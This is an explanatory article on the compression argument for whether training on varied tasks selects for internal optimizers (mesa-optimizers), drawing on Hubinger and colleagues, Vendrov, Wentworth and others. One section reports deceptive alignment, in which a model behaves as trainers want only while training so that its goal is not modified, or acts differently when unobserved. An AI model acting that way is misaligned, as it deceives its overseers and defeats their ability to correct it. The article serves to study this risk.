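# The compression argument: does training on varied tasks select for general optimizers over heuristics?

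## What is the compression argument, and which ideas does it rest on?

The compression argument, from AI safety, holds that training a neural network on many varied tasks is more likely to produce one general procedure that works out an answer to each problem as it arrives than a large stock of separate rules, because the general procedure takes less information to specify. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure, usually gradient descent, changes the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs score well, so nobody writes the program they come to encode.

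Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the compression argument its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They cared whether training selects for general optimizers because an optimizer must evaluate its possible answers by some standard, and that standard need not match the one its trainers used.

### Three ways through a maze

Suppose a neural network is trained on many mazes to steer a robot from the entrance to the end, given a map of each maze. The network's *policy* is its whole mapping from maps to moves. At least three very different policies could score well.

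One way for a robot to solve mazes is with a *lookup table*, which stores a separate answer for each case. The robot recognises the maze and replays the stored route. Another is wall-following, in which the robot keeps its right hand on a wall as it walks. This is a *heuristic*, a rule that gives good outputs in a limited range of cases without comparing alternatives. It works in any maze whose walls are all connected. If free-standing walls surround the goal, the robot may circle back to where it began.

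The remaining policy is a path-finding procedure. It marks the entrance 0, each open square beside the entrance 1, each unmarked open square beside those 2, and so on until it reaches the end of the maze. It then traces the numbers back down to find a shortest route. This works on every maze that has a route, including mazes created after training ended.

Path-finding is a kind of *search*, a process that is given a particular problem, such as a maze, and looks for a good solution at run time. Authors differ on what counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through settings of the parameters. They call it the *base optimizer* because it selects the network. If the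 selected network runs a search of its own, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, with "mesa" meaning one level below, as the opposite of "meta", one level above. A network that ran the path-finding procedure would be a mesa-optimizer, but one that held the table or the wall-following rule would not.

Whether something is an optimizer, in this sense, depends on how it works internally, not on what it achieves. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization; the person who designed it did the optimizing. Likewise, a table filled with the path-finder's own routes would move the robot through the training mazes exactly as the path-finder does, so only an unfamiliar maze would reveal the difference between them.

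### Simplicity in bits

The *description length* of a policy is the number of bits needed to specify it in some fixed language. To compare the three policies with invented figures, suppose a typical route has 100 moves, each in one of four directions. Each move takes 2 bits, so a route takes 200 bits and a table for N mazes takes 200N bits, not counting the bits needed to tell the mazes apart. Suppose the path-finding program is 500 characters of code, or 4,000 bits, however many mazes there are. Wall-following might take only 800 bits, but if it fails on one maze in ten and each failure requires a stored route as a patch, its total length is 800 + 20N bits.

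The table is the shortest description for up to four mazes, and patched wall-following is the shortest for five to 159. Beyond 160 mazes, the path-finder is the shortest, and the difference grows with every maze added. This shift illustrates the compression argument. When it happens depends on how often wall-following fails. If wall-following failed on only one maze in a hundred, the path-finder would not become the shortest description until the training passed 1,600 mazes.

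*Kolmogorov complexity*, the limiting case of description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output or behaviour. No general method can compute it, and it ignores running time. Ivan Vendrov's 2022 post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow to be practical. The maze policies show the same trade-off between length and speed. The table needs a single lookup, while the shorter path-finder may have to number hundreds of squares before the robot moves. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger likewise described a lookup table as large and fast and an optimizer as small and slow.

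*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to pick simpler functions among those that fit the data, under some stated measure of simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, state it as a sum of two costs. For a model p and a set of training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, the total is

total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x).

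L(p) is the description length of the model. The second term adds up the bits needed to specify each example's correct label given the model's prediction, so it is small when the model predicts well. The patches on the wall-following rule correspond to this second term, since they start at zero bits and grow with the number of mazes.

The formula implies that a bias towards simplicity does not by itself favour general solutions. Marty and colleagues give the example of a network that has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. Water in the background is an easy and usually correct clue. With few photographs, a rule based on the background gives the smaller total, even though it fails on a water bird standing on land. The more complex rule, based on the bird's body, gives the smaller total only once there are enough examples on which the background rule fails, and that point comes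 sooner when training conditions are more diverse. So the compression argument needs varied tasks as well as a preference for simplicity.

### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Good performance on varied tasks requires complex behaviour, so a policy written out case by case would be very long.
2. Among policies that perform about equally well, training favours simple ones, in the sense of short descriptions.
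3. A search procedure specifies complex behaviour briefly, because it contains a method for finding answers and not the answers themselves.
4. Therefore, training on varied tasks favours networks that search.

According to the compression argument, training favors general optimizers over heuristics, other things being equal, but the argument includes no estimate of how strong this effect is. The effect also doesn't apply to every task. Tic-tac-toe can be played perfectly with a short set of rules, so search would not give a network trained on it a shorter algorithm.

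The argument still appears in recent work. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing systems of many AI agents, lists compression first among three pressures towards mesa-optimization. It holds that diverse environments amplify this pressure because encoding the policy directly would take exponentially more parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a physics-oriented introduction to the field, describes the mesa-optimizer as a model that searches for a good answer instead of memorizing one for each situation.

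### Why it matters whether networks search

The 2019 paper asked when trained models will be optimizers and what their objectives will be when they are. The compression argument is one of several answers to the first question, but it matters because of the second. Gradient descent selects a network by its outputs and does not directly set its objective. In the interview, Hubinger imagined training a network on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end. The network could learn to aim for either the end of the maze or the arrow, and its behaviour on those mazes would be the same. If the arrow were instead somewhere in the middle of a larger maze, a capable network with the wrong aim would competently navigate to the wrong place.

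In *deceptive alignment*, a more troubling version of this mismatch, a model with a different goal behaves as its trainers want so that it won't be modified. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that moves around a small grid for five rounds, only the first two of which are training. The trainers reward it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B three times.

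Only a system that compares courses of action can arrive at deceptive alignment by itself. The 2019 paper lists three conditions for deceptive alignment, and all three apply to a mesa-optimizer. It must have an objective that extends across parameter updates, some model of what the training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Scott Alexander's explainer *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) illustrates the difference between reflexes and planning with a strawberry-picking robot that has learned to throw strawberries at whatever shines, which in training was a metal bucket. Its programmers test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot is a collection of reflexes, it throws the fruit at the lamp, and they see the fault and correct it. A planner clever enough to foresee the correction would use the bucket until nobody was watching.

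Since 2019, the place to look for such planners has shifted to reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the outcomes of a model's actions. In November 2025, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training a model purely to predict text should produce a predictor, not an agent, and that experience with much larger models had borne this out. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that this stage alone creates a catastrophic problem had fallen from 5–10% to 1–5%. Hubinger was now more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also hold that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and have to be trained to act like optimizers.

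### The rival picture

Instead of an internal optimizer or a simple table, a network could use many heuristics, each of limited scope, that together produce skilful behaviour. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, consisted mostly of a "grab bag of heuristics" that gradient descent had selected because they led to wins, even though the system looked like it was trying to win.

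*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence from arithmetic by examining how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The researchers replaced the activity of individual components with activity recorded on other prompts and measured how far the answer shifted. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple rule that the researchers could name. For instance, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Many such small increases combine to give 158 the highest score. The models had neither memorized the sums nor learned the short procedure that children learn for them.

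This result is some evidence against the idea that training finds the shortest program, but the tests were narrow. Each prompt contained two numbers and one operation, and the model had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

Hägele and colleagues studied models' behaviour rather than their internals. They asked models the same questions many times and split the errors into a consistent part and a part that varied from run to run. The varying part made up a larger share of the errors when the models reasoned or acted for longer, which fits poorly with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This result does not rule out search, because an unreliable search would also produce scattered mistakes.

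### Where the argument is open to dispute

It is also unclear what compression would select. The path-finder takes its destination from the map, and a network could contain a compact procedure of that kind without having the lasting goal of its own that deceptive alignment also requires.

Premise 2 raises the question of whether gradient descent prefers short descriptions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about which notion they mean and in what sense training selects for it. The vagueness is hard to avoid because, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes, any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so is biased towards simplicity on that measure. For the argument to work, real training must favour short descriptions on some measure, and search must have a short description on that same measure. *Minimum Neural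 Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) offers theoretical support for a link between training and description length, through the common practice of keeping a network's parameters small. However, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), which surveys attempts to explain why networks generalize, finds that they all appeal to simpler models but do not prove that an individual model's simplicity is connected to its success on new data.

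Another difficulty is that a large network may be under no pressure to compress. The table for 1,000 mazes in the example above takes up 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, which is a tiny fraction of the capacity of a network with billions of parameters.

Search also takes time, which description length doesn't measure. Vendrov treats a trained network as a computation with a fixed number of sequential steps, on the order of 50, and argues that any steps it uses to compare candidates can't be used for a better direct policy.

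Finally, premise 3 establishes at most that search is shorter than a table, not that it is the shortest policy that works. In the maze example, a crude rule with a list of exceptions was the shortest working policy until training included more than 160 mazes.

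## How does the argument get from varied tasks to an internal optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why varied tasks might produce an internal optimizer. The first, which might be called the delegation argument, is that a network can do some of the work of finding good actions that the training process would otherwise do. The second is that a search procedure has a shorter description than a long list of answers. Strictly speaking, only the second is the compression argument. Restatements often merge the two, as *Institutional AI* does when it treats varied environments as amplifying the pressure to compress. But the two arguments rest on different premises, and for some networks they lead to different predictions.

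### The delegation argument

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, using a definition from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The number of bits is −log₂ of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one a process achieved, so each extra bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is a quarter and the process has applied 2 bits of optimization.

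The delegation argument starts from the hypothesis that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. If only one policy in a million performs well enough, picking one out takes about 20 bits. Training can supply all of them by selecting parameters that already suit the task, or it can select a network that searches and so supplies some of the bits itself each time it runs. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers only had to optimize it once, whereas the program had to optimize again in every game.

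The difference matters when tasks vary, because training has to spread its effort over all of them, while a search at run time works only on the problem at hand. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. Suppose an environment consists of N instances, such as N mazes, and each instance requires a completely different policy. The model has three other quantities:

- P is the optimization, in bits, that the base optimizer applies over the whole of training. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
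- x is the optimization, in bits, that the trained network applies to each instance at run time.
- f(x) is the part of P that the base optimizer has to spend to get a network capable of x bits of search.

The base optimizer spends the remainder, P − f(x), on tuning the network's policy for the N instances, so each instance receives (P − f(x))/N bits. The search adds x bits to every instance. If training raises the lowest level of performance as far as it can, it selects the amount of search that makes the total per instance largest:

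x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P.

The total stops rising where its derivative, 1 − f′(x)/N, reaches zero, which gives f′(x*) = N. Here f′(x) is the number of training bits needed for one more bit of search. If the base optimizer used N training bits on tuning instead, each of the N instances would gain one bit. So another bit of search raises the total as long as it takes fewer than N training bits, and search that takes more training bits becomes worthwhile as N grows. This assumes that each bit of search takes more training bits than the one before. If every bit took the same number c, the best network would do no search when N was below c and as much as the budget allowed when N was above c.

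Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. Suppose, for example, that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. Then f′(x) = 2x, so x* = N/2. With 20 instances, the best network does 10 bits of search. Training uses 100 bits to produce that search, and the remaining 9,900 provide 495 per instance, for a total of 505. A network that did no search would get 500, so search adds little. With 150 instances, the best network does 75 bits of search, which takes 5,625 bits of training and leaves about 29 bits of tuning per instance. The total is about 104 bits, against 67 without search. At 200 instances, producing the search takes all 10,000 bits, so x stays at 100 however many more instances there are.

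The function f(x) = x² is unrealistic because it makes a little search worthwhile even for a single instance, since f(x) is much smaller than x when x is near zero. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a large part of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all. We can account for this by adding a fixed amount F, so that f(x) = F + x² for any x above zero, and f(0) = 0. A network that searches should still do N/2 bits of search, but its advantage over a network that doesn't search is now N/4 − F/N bits per instance. This is positive only when N > 2√F. If F is 2,500, search is worthwhile only with more than 100 instances.

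| Instances (N) | Bits per instance without search | With search, f(x) = x² | With search, f(x) = 2,500 + x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 505 | 380 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| 150 | 67 | 104 | 88 |
| 400 | 25 | 100 | 87 |

The 2√F threshold holds only if the training budget is at least 2F. If F were 9,100, training would have only 900 bits left to improve the search, so the search could reach at most 30 bits. It would then do better than tuning only beyond 333 instances, rather than the 191 that 2√F gives. If F were more than 10,000, training would never produce a network that searches, however varied the tasks.

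### The compression argument

The compression argument depends only on a preference for short descriptions, not on a training budget. A mesa-optimizer can save bits by storing a method instead of a list of answers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it can also save bits by working out the important features of its environment at run time, since it then needs less information about them in advance.

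Let b be the number of bits it takes to store the answer to one instance, and S the number of bits it takes to specify a search procedure that works on all of them. A lookup table for N instances takes N·b bits, and the procedure takes S bits whatever N is. The two are equal at

N = S/b,

and the procedure is shorter for any larger N. In the earlier maze example, a route took 200 bits and the path-finding program 4,000, so the break-even between those two policies is 20 mazes. The maps don't count towards S, because the network receives them as input. If it had to find its way without a map, it would need to store the map or explore.

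*Institutional AI* says that encoding a policy directly takes exponentially more parameters, but in this formula the table grows only in proportion to N. N itself can still grow exponentially with the number of features in the environment. If 20 features can each be present or absent, and each combination needs its own answer, there are about a million instances.

Since the break-even depends on b as well as N, long answers can favor a general procedure even when there are few tasks. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single maze. If the maze is long and complicated enough, a list of every turn takes more bits than a general procedure for finding a path through any maze. With 2 bits per move and a 4,000-bit path-finder, the list is longer once the route exceeds 2,000 moves. A base optimizer that selected for short descriptions might then find a network that can solve all mazes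 after training on only one.

The delegation argument gives no such result for a single maze, because all the training goes toward that maze. This affects one precaution that Hubinger and colleagues suggest, which is to train many AI systems on narrow tasks instead of training one general system. Narrow training lowers N, which weakens the delegation argument. It weakens the compression argument less if the narrow task still needs long and complicated answers.

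The amount of training also affects the two arguments differently. Suppose that exactly one route works in each maze, so that filling in a table entry takes 200 bits of optimization. With P = 10,000, training can fill in the whole table for up to 50 mazes. Search can't improve on that, because the table already solves every maze. (The model doesn't capture this because it treats every additional bit as an improvement.) So the delegation argument favours search only beyond 50 mazes, while the compression argument favours it from the 21st. With twenty times as much training, the delegation argument would favour search only beyond 1,000 mazes, but the break-even for compression would still be 20.

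Hubinger and colleagues make a similar concession about the models of 2019. Developers used far more computation to train most of those models than to run them, so it generally seemed better for training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of highly tuned heuristics. In the AXRP interview two years later, Hubinger guessed that most systems still had no internal search, but stressed that nobody could look inside them well enough to know. Hubinger's closest example was RL², an OpenAI system that trained in many different reinforcement learning environments and had to work out what was going on in each. It learned to do reinforcement learning as a result, but it was unclear whether it did so by searching.

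Board games were the main exception. In 2019 the best programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) used tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. A trained network estimated which moves were promising and how good the resulting positions were. Hubinger and colleagues use these games in both arguments. They thought tuned heuristics alone didn't scale to such varied, branching games, and that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, given reasonable limits on computation. They also cite the games as cases where compression should help most, because one strategy works well across an enormous number of possible positions.

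The board games show that a single search procedure can cope with great variety, but not that training would discover one, because programmers wrote the tree search by hand. The games also suggest that S can be large. The tree search is a short program, but it plays well only with the trained network's estimates, and a network that learned to play this way would have to store both.

Compression can't help if the answers share no pattern. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to benefit from it. There are 2^N ways to label N inputs with yes or no, but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs are more than 10 bits shorter than the list of labels. So fewer than one random labelling in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For nearly all the others, the shortest policy is essentially the table.

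### Different answers from one method

The delegation model assumes that every instance requires a completely distinct policy, while the compression argument requires the instances to have something in common. Both can hold if the instances have different answers but share a method for finding them. For example, two mazes may share no stretch of route, so practising the route through one doesn't help with the other. The same path-finding algorithm still solves both, because in any maze a shortest route to a square contains a shortest route to the square before it on that route.

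The compression argument needs this common method to keep S fixed as N grows. If each new instance needed its own procedure, the collection of procedures would grow as the table does, and probably faster.

The delegation argument also depends on the instances sharing structure, although the formula doesn't include this condition. N random labels count as N instances that each require a distinct answer, so the formula implies that networks should do more search as N increases. But a network that tried both labels at run time could not check which was right. In a maze, by contrast, the network can use the map to check whether a route reaches the end. Search can contribute its x bits only if the network can test whether an answer is good for an instance it has never seen, and it can do that without much added complexity only if the same test works for many instances.

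A theorem about learning related tasks shows how a common method can spread its cost over different answers. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, considers a learner faced with tasks such as telling "A" from all other characters and telling "B" from all other characters. The answers differ, but a preprocessing stage that corrects small rotations and shifts of the image helps with every letter. With n such tasks, the number of examples that the learner needs for each one grows as

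a + b/n,

where a is the number it would need if it already knew the right features, and b (which here has nothing to do with table entries) measures how complex the possible sets of features are. With invented values of 100 for a and 10,000 for b, a learner with one task needs 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 200 per task, and with 10,000 tasks it needs 101.

Baxter also shows that features that work for enough training tasks will probably work for new tasks from the same environment. In an earlier experiment that Baxter describes, researchers used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of how similar two images are. They then kept the measure fixed while learning to recognise 2,600 characters it had not been trained on.

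Baxter's theorem counts examples rather than bits of description, but the number of examples per task needed to learn what the tasks share shrinks with n in the same way as the bits per task needed for search in the delegation model. The step from shared structure to search has a weakness, though, because the preprocessing stage is useful for every letter but doesn't compare alternatives or pursue an objective. Varied tasks with common structure therefore favour learning something the tasks can share, which could be a search procedure or something else.

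### What happens when the assumptions are relaxed

Hubinger and colleagues call the delegation model a toy that makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". Dropping some of these assumptions makes little difference to the model's conclusion, but dropping others can reverse it.

The assumption that policies are wholly distinct makes a large difference. Suppose 150 instances fall into 10 groups, and one policy works for every instance in a group. Training then has to tune only 10 policies, so N is 10 rather than 150. With f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, search raises the total from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5, and it isn't worth having if setting it up takes any sizeable amount of optimization power. By the same reasoning, adding a thousand mazes that wall-following can solve doesn't increase N.

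N is often hard to count in practice. Hubinger and colleagues can't say, for example, whether N is larger in an environment that always has the same high-level features but random details, or in one that has two very different categories of instance, each fairly uniform. They suggest holding diversity fixed at every level but one and considering what happens as diversity at that level varies. Researchers can then use the model to compare two versions of one environment, but not to calculate how much variety a real training set contains.

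The model also puts no limit on x, though Hubinger and colleagues note that there must be one, because a network has limited computing power at run time. Suppose the limit is 10 bits. With f(x) = x² and 150 instances, the total falls from 104 bits to 76, of which search supplies 10. If search also takes 2,500 bits to set up, it improves the total only beyond 260 instances, instead of 100. As N grows further, the tuning per instance shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10 bits. If the tasks require 20 bits, the network then falls short with or without search, and more variety only makes it worse.

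The tightness of the limit depends on how the network searches. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes a very simple method, which draws n candidate answers from a model and keeps the best. This changes the distribution of answers by at most log n − (n − 1)/n in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. On this measure, 10 bits of selection take about 2,800 candidates, and every further bit doubles the number. The 75 bits of search in the example with 150 instances would take about 10²³ candidates.

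A practical search therefore has to rule out many candidates at once. The path-finder does this. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 moves, but it finds a shortest route by numbering each square of the maze no more than once. So the limit on x depends on whether the tasks have a structure that a search can exploit, as well as on the size of the network. (A penalty on running time would lower the limit further.)

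The argument also assumes that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they accept that f isn't completely independent of N. But a search procedure needs information about what its possible moves do and what counts as success. A maze solver can't play chess until it has the rules of chess. Suppose that each new instance adds k bits of this information to what search requires, so that f(x) = x² + kN. The total per instance then falls by k, and search is worth using only when N > 4k.

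That merely postpones the switch to search if x has no limit, but it can prevent the switch altogether if x is limited. If the network can do at most 10 bits of search and each instance requires 10 bits of its own knowledge, search never has an advantage, however large N is. So the delegation argument is strong for a thousand mazes that follow the same rules, and much weaker for a thousand games that each have different rules, even though the games seem more varied.

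The compression argument has a simplification of its own, since the break-even at S/b compares only two policies. The two-part sum from Marty and colleagues allows a more general comparison. Let L be a candidate's description length and d its average cost in bits per training example. If one candidate has the smaller fixed cost L₁ and the other has the smaller cost per example d₂, the second becomes the shorter overall when the number of examples passes

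(L₂ − L₁)/(d₁ − d₂).

For the table, L₁ is zero and d₁ is b, so the formula again gives S/b if the search procedure makes no errors. For patched wall-following, it gives (4,000 − 800)/20 = 160 mazes, as before, which is eight times the break-even for the table. A policy made of reusable parts could delay the switch further.

Marty and colleagues distinguish the number of examples from the number of distinct environments. If a training set keeps gaining examples from the same few environments, slightly better predictions on every example can eventually outweigh the extra length of a solution that memorizes details of those environments. They tested this by training networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image carried a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network could use them only by memorizing the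 patterns, and a larger bank took more bits to memorize.

As the amount of data increased, the networks changed solutions in the order that the compression theory predicted. A general rule replaced a simple shortcut once there was enough data, and memorized watermarks could replace the general rule when there was even more. To favour a general procedure, training therefore has to keep adding new instances, not just more examples of the old ones.

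## Does compression favour search, and would that search have a goal?

Even if varied training favours a general procedure, the compression argument must also show that this procedure is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a compressed policy can use general features of the task instead of memorized outputs, and they give a mesa-optimizer as "an example of such a policy". The example shows that search is one way to compress a policy, but it is the shortest way only for some tasks.

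Later restatements tend to skip this step. *Institutional AI* describes base optimizers as favouring compact algorithms that run their own internal search, as if compact algorithms always used search. *Deep Learning for Physicists* likewise mentions only search and memorization, although ordinary numerical computing has many algorithms that do neither.

### General procedures that compare nothing

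Suppose the task is to find the straight line that best fits a set of points, where "best" means that the squared vertical distances from the points to the line have the smallest possible sum. Take the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7) and a line y = p + qx. Calculus turns the condition for the smallest sum into two equations:

3p + 6q = 12

6p + 14q = 29

Gaussian elimination solves the equations by subtracting multiples of one from another. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second leaves 2q = 5, so q is 2.5 and p is −1. No other line fits these points better, and the procedure found this one without considering any others.

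The same method works for any number of points and variables. If X is the table of inputs and y the list of outputs, the best coefficients are

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped and the exponent −1 stands for matrix inversion. (The formula needs XᵀX to have an inverse.) Like the path-finder, a program for this formula has the same length however many cases it has to handle, so it has everything that compression rewards. Yet it isn't an optimizer in the 2019 sense. The aim of a small squared error went into deriving the formula, and the program itself contains only arithmetic. It is closer to the bottle cap, whose designer did the optimizing.

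A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can hold a procedure like this. As *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) points out, the formula needs only multiplication, transposition and inversion. Simplified "linear" transformers perform the first two trivially and can approximate the third. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) gives a construction based on Newton's iteration, which improves an estimate M of the inverse of a matrix S by repeating

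M_new = 2M − MSM.

For example, to invert the single number 4 from a first guess of 0.1, the iteration gives 0.16, then about 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499, approaching 0.25. The network computes one step per layer and uses three more layers to set up the calculation and five to read out the prediction, so k steps take k + 8 layers. It applies the same arithmetic at every step and never compares one estimate with another.

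Those constructions prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a linear transformer on millions of tasks in which it had to fill in a missing block of a matrix, sometimes a single number and sometimes a larger slice. They gave the network no equations and no hint that the tasks were related. When they worked out algebraically what it had learned, they found the same update rule in three different settings, including one that spread the computation across separate parts. As the argument from varied tasks predicts, the network learned one compact method instead of many. But the method was an iterative solver for a kind of linear algebra, and nothing about it suggests a planner.

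Varied tasks can also force a network to learn about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a proof that any agent that performs near-optimally on a diverse enough set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of what its actions lead to. A planner would use such a model to compare actions, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to do so, because it recovers the predictions from the agent's behaviour and the goals it receives. The agent's policy could encode those predictions in any form.

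### Two meanings of "search"

In August 2022, Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth publicly disagreed about whether training selects for search, and much of their disagreement turned out to be about what "search" means.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is. Vendrov's central examples are gradient descent and A*, a path-finding algorithm that explores promising places first. The central counter-example is a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a target and acts on the difference. Vendrov also contrasts AlphaZero, which considers tens of thousands of positions before it moves when its tree search is switched on, with AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that very likely doesn't do this.

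Wentworth's post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* uses "search" more broadly. It defines general-purpose search as any process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Under this definition, evaluating consequences is only a way to judge whether the process works, and the process need not do it internally.

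Vendrov objected that Wentworth's definition would count Gauss-Jordan elimination, a variant of the procedure above, as a search algorithm, which "seems quite strange". Another participant thought the definition would cover lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that the definition rules out methods specific to a small number of problems, and that general problem solving is what matters for arguments about mesa-optimization.

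| Process | Search for Vendrov? | Search for Wentworth? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No, because it covers only the stored cases |
| Gaussian elimination | No | Arguably, for the class of linear problems |
| A* path-finding | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| A person planning a difficult project | Only slightly | Yes |

The two definitions differ most in the last row. Vendrov estimated that human problem solvers evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities directly and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest, which makes their reasoning "not very search-like". Wentworth considers the same reasoning the best example of search.

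The broader definition makes it easier to argue that compression favours search, because more of the compact, general procedures count as search. It also weakens the conclusion. If elimination counts as search, a network that searches may not represent an objective or weigh alternatives, and the original concern was about an objective inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is the strictest here, since it requires both a search through possibilities and an explicitly represented objective.

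Researchers who tried to turn these definitions into experiments found them hard to apply. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) note that people disagree even about whether natural selection counts as search, and suggest asking how a process narrows a large space of possibilities to one solution. By 2024, Rubi Hudson had come to think that looking for search inside networks raised so many conceptual problems that it might not be worth pursuing (*Searching for Searching for Search*).

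### Wentworth's case for general-purpose search

Wentworth begins with the varied tasks one colleague had done at work, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. Most of the tasks came up only once, so a stock of ready-made solutions can't explain how the colleague managed them.

The first part of the case is the compression argument. A system that meets varied problems needs generality, and a pressure for compactness favours getting it from a few general pieces instead of many specialised ones. (Wentworth derives this pressure from the share of parameter space that a compact policy takes up.) This alone doesn't show that the pieces would include a search, since they could be something like a matrix solver. The rest of the case is about why they would include one, and how it could be efficient enough to be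 useful.

People plan by using constraints to narrow their options. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, because time is the tightest constraint. They can choose the shop later, because shops are everywhere. Frozen food has to go home quickly, which favours an hour at the end of the day. Each constraint rules out a huge number of plans without the shopper listing them. Many people picture search differently, as what Wentworth calls "babble and prune", in which a system generates whole candidate plans and throws out the bad ones. This is usually hopeless, because good plans are a tiny fraction of all plans.

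Efficient search therefore needs heuristics to guide it, but heuristics are specialised. Distance to the destination, for example, helps with driving but not with moderating a debate. If every new task required its own heuristics, the description of a general search would grow with the number of tasks, and search would lose its compression advantage. Wentworth gives two answers to this objection.

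One is that a general method can produce heuristics when they are needed. The best-understood method is *relaxation*:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints.
2. Ignore most of them.
3. Solve the easier problem that remains.
4. Use its solution as a guide to the original problem.

In a maze, the constraints are the walls. Without them, the shortest route from any square to the exit is a straight line. A* can add the length of that line to the number of steps already taken and explore the square with the lowest total first. If two squares are both 10 steps from the entrance, but one is 5 squares from the exit in a straight line and the other is 12, their totals are 15 and 22, so A* explores the nearer one first. Walls can lengthen a route but never shorten it, so the estimate is never too high, and A* still finds a shortest route. The network wouldn't have to store this heuristic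 for mazes if it could generate it from the rule against crossing walls.

Wentworth's other answer is that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with little free time, "find a free hour first" helps in planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. Straight-line distance helps a driver reach almost any town. Such heuristics work for many goals because the environment imposes the same constraints on them, such as money, time, traffic and physical law, which limit nearly everything a person might want to do. Stored solutions to common subproblems are useful for the same reason, but Wentworth doesn't count them as heuristics, because they speed up a search without steering it.

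The delegation argument fails if every new instance requires too much knowledge of its own, and these two answers partly address that weakness. A network needs to store heuristics about an environment only once, however many goals arise there, and it may not need to store heuristics generated by relaxation at all. This helps more when a thousand tasks share one world than when a thousand games have different rules, unless the network receives the rules as part of its input.

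Finally, search is *recursive*, meaning it can call itself to solve subproblems. A driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for a route to Sacramento and then one from Sacramento to Seattle. The whole trip and its two legs are all route-finding problems, so one procedure can solve them if it takes the start and destination as inputs. If Seattle were built into the procedure, the network would need a separate one for each stop along the way. Wentworth concludes that recursion favours a *retargetable* search, one that takes its goal as an input, because a single compact piece can then do many jobs. NicholasKees and janus add that this applies even to a system trained for only one purpose, since its subproblems still have different targets.

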